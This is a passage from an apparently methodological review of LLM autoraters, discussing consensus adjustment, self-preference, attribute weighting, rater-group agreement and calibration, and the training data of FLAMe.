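Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result in *UDA* by moving autoraters' ratings towards their consensus. Ten models answered the same prompts and compared one another's answers. Each autorater's verdicts produce a table of Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a model's score by more if it was unexpected. A small neural network adjusts each update to the ratings. It receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the autorater's own answer to the prompt, and sets how much the comparison should count and how decisive the win was. The network is trained without human labels to bring each autorater's table closer to the average table.

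On 100 new prompts, adjusting each autorater's scores raised the autoraters' average correlation with human scores for the ten models from 0.65 to 0.81. With only ten models, a single correlation of 0.81 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.37 to 0.95. Averaging the ten autoraters' unadjusted scores gave a higher correlation, 0.89. So a developer who already runs all ten autoraters would do better to average their scores than to adjust each one.

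The same experiment shows that autoraters can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the autorater's own answer, the autoraters' scores became slightly more alike than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below the starting point.

Consensus helps when the autoraters' errors cancel out. Suppose three autoraters misjudge a model by +3, −1 and −2 points. Their average error is zero, so moving each score towards the average makes it more accurate. If the errors are +3, +2 and +1, the average error is 2, and moving all three scores to the average leaves the total error at 6. The theorem that accompanies *UDA* guarantees that the total error won't grow under a simplified version of the method, but not that it will shrink.

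*UDA* targets self-preference, which does differ in sign between autoraters. Before the adjustment, autoraters' scores for their own answers ranged from 21 per cent below the other autoraters' scores to 56 per cent above. The human comparison also uses average scores for whole models, in which many errors on single answers cancel out. Consensus should therefore work for ranking models when each autorater mainly favours itself, but it should work poorly for judging single answers on criteria where models make the same mistakes, as in the results on Indian languages. Finding out which situation applies requires a sample of human labels.

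Agreement among autoraters also needs to be corrected for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement overstated the autoraters' consistency, especially when one verdict was much more common than the other. Agreement was lowest on matters of interpretation such as cultural sensitivity.

Noise in human ratings can exaggerate the difference between autoraters and people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three autoraters rate the responses of 25 models. The autoraters' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. Contreras attributes the difference to a bias in autoraters. But the human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other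 measure to √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for this noise by dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives 0.79, so noise may explain most of the gap.

### The same observations with different weights

Autoraters can also choose different winners while describing the responses in much the same way. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 autoraters about 50,000 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two autoraters picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attributes. In one case, 19 autoraters split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

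That 85.9 per cent counts only attributes on which each autorater gave the same answer in both orders, which leaves out their least certain judgments. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When the autoraters chose different winners, they agreed 91.5 per cent of the time on harmfulness but only 64.2 per cent on factual accuracy and 66.0 per cent on whether the final answer was correct, so some of their disagreements about the winner were about facts.

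To measure how much each attribute counts, Cao and colleagues fit a logistic regression to each autorater's choices:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d indicates which response has more of an attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The weights were stable when Cao and colleagues refitted them on different halves of the data, but they differed between autoraters. Gemma-3-27B, for example, weighted empathy above correctness. People showed the same pattern in a small study with seven raters and 21 disputed cases, where agreement was 92.8 per cent on attributes and 57.6 per cent on the winner.

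A developer can replace an autorater's own weights with weights fitted to labels from the people whose judgments matter. This raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent and helped all 21 autoraters. The gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points without one dataset that has obvious differences in style. Some reference labels came from AI systems or answer keys, so only part of the gain is in agreement with people. With 256 labels per dataset, new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four models compared, but with all the data, fine-tuning worked better for three of the four.

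The regression's best weights depend on whose labels they have to match, so they would need refitting for each rater population. Longer responses, for example, tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. The regression produces a probability as well as a winner, but Cao and colleagues judge the results by accuracy.

### Agreement within a group of raters

An autorater can agree well with raters as a whole but poorly with some of them. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of raters with different views. Autoraters that followed the large group usually passed the study's test, while those that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated the pool. Passing on pooled labels is therefore weak evidence that an autorater agrees with a minority of raters.

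Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from that group. For safety judgments, differences between groups would be hard to separate from noise because overall agreement is so weak. Agreement among all human raters of DICES-350 is 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test. Adding an autorater lowered agreement to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the 11 models and raised it to 0.22 for Gemma-3-12B.

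Evidence on language is just as limited. The five autoraters that fell short on two criteria in Indian languages had no matching test in English, so the shortfall could come from the criteria, the culture or the language. The number of answers also ranged from 300 in Hindi to 60 in Odia. With 60 answers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, which is too large to rank the languages.

The difference in agreement between *MKA* and Morabito and colleagues' study also can't show whether autoraters agree more with experts than with non-experts, because the tasks differ as well as the raters. The *MKA* graders were professionals applying exact criteria, while Morabito and colleagues' raters were members of their own laboratory judging humour and persuasion. A direct test needs experts and non-experts to rate the same responses.

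### Calibration within a group of raters

An autorater can agree with the majority of a group of raters and still be poorly calibrated for that group. Suppose it gives a conversation a probability of 0.8 of being unsafe, and 80 per cent of raters in one group call the conversation unsafe, compared with 60 per cent in another. The autorater's verdict matches the majority in both groups, but its probability is right for the first group and 0.2 too high for the second. Lower agreement with individual raters doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because an autorater that reported 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would be calibrated for both but agree with fewer individuals in the second.

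Neither Omar and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues test whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every group of raters. The group test that Omar and colleagues propose compares labels, and the correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues report would stay the same if an autorater added a point to every score. Calibration over the whole population doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for every group, as the earlier example of a changing mix of raters showed.

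Lin's interviews provide partial evidence about gender, though for the people being rated and not the raters. Women reported slightly more symptoms than men, but the difference could be due to chance. Sixteen per cent of the autoraters rated men as having more symptoms than women on average, so they overrated men relative to women when compared with the participants' own answers. This shows a difference in average error, but doesn't establish whether a given score means something different for men and women.

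### Whose judgments FLAMe learned from

The judgments used to train FLAMe, a foundational autorater, come from earlier studies and include votes by Chatbot Arena visitors and Reddit users, along with ratings by hired annotators. Vu and colleagues describe the data as primarily English and warn that FLAMe may do poorly in other languages.

For coding, Vu and colleagues paired correct programs with faulty ones, and for mathematics they paired human solutions with incorrect solutions from models. The labels for these pairs follow from how they were built rather than from anyone's opinion, so it hardly matters who the rater is. The choice of raters matters much more for helpfulness, creativity and safety, where another group could have given different verdicts.

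FLAMe's three-part format has no standard field for identifying the rater, and the published example about the sculpture doesn't identify one. When two raters disagree about the same response, FLAMe can therefore learn only how often each verdict occurs among that dataset's raters. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that FLAMe may reproduce its raters' biases about race or gender, but CoBBLEr, the benchmark they used to audit it, doesn't test for either kind of bias.

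A developer could add the rater's group to the context part of the format, which accepts any named field. However, Omar and colleagues note that many existing datasets omit the identities of their annotators. Without that information, a developer cannot train an autorater to predict one group's verdicts or check its calibration for that group.
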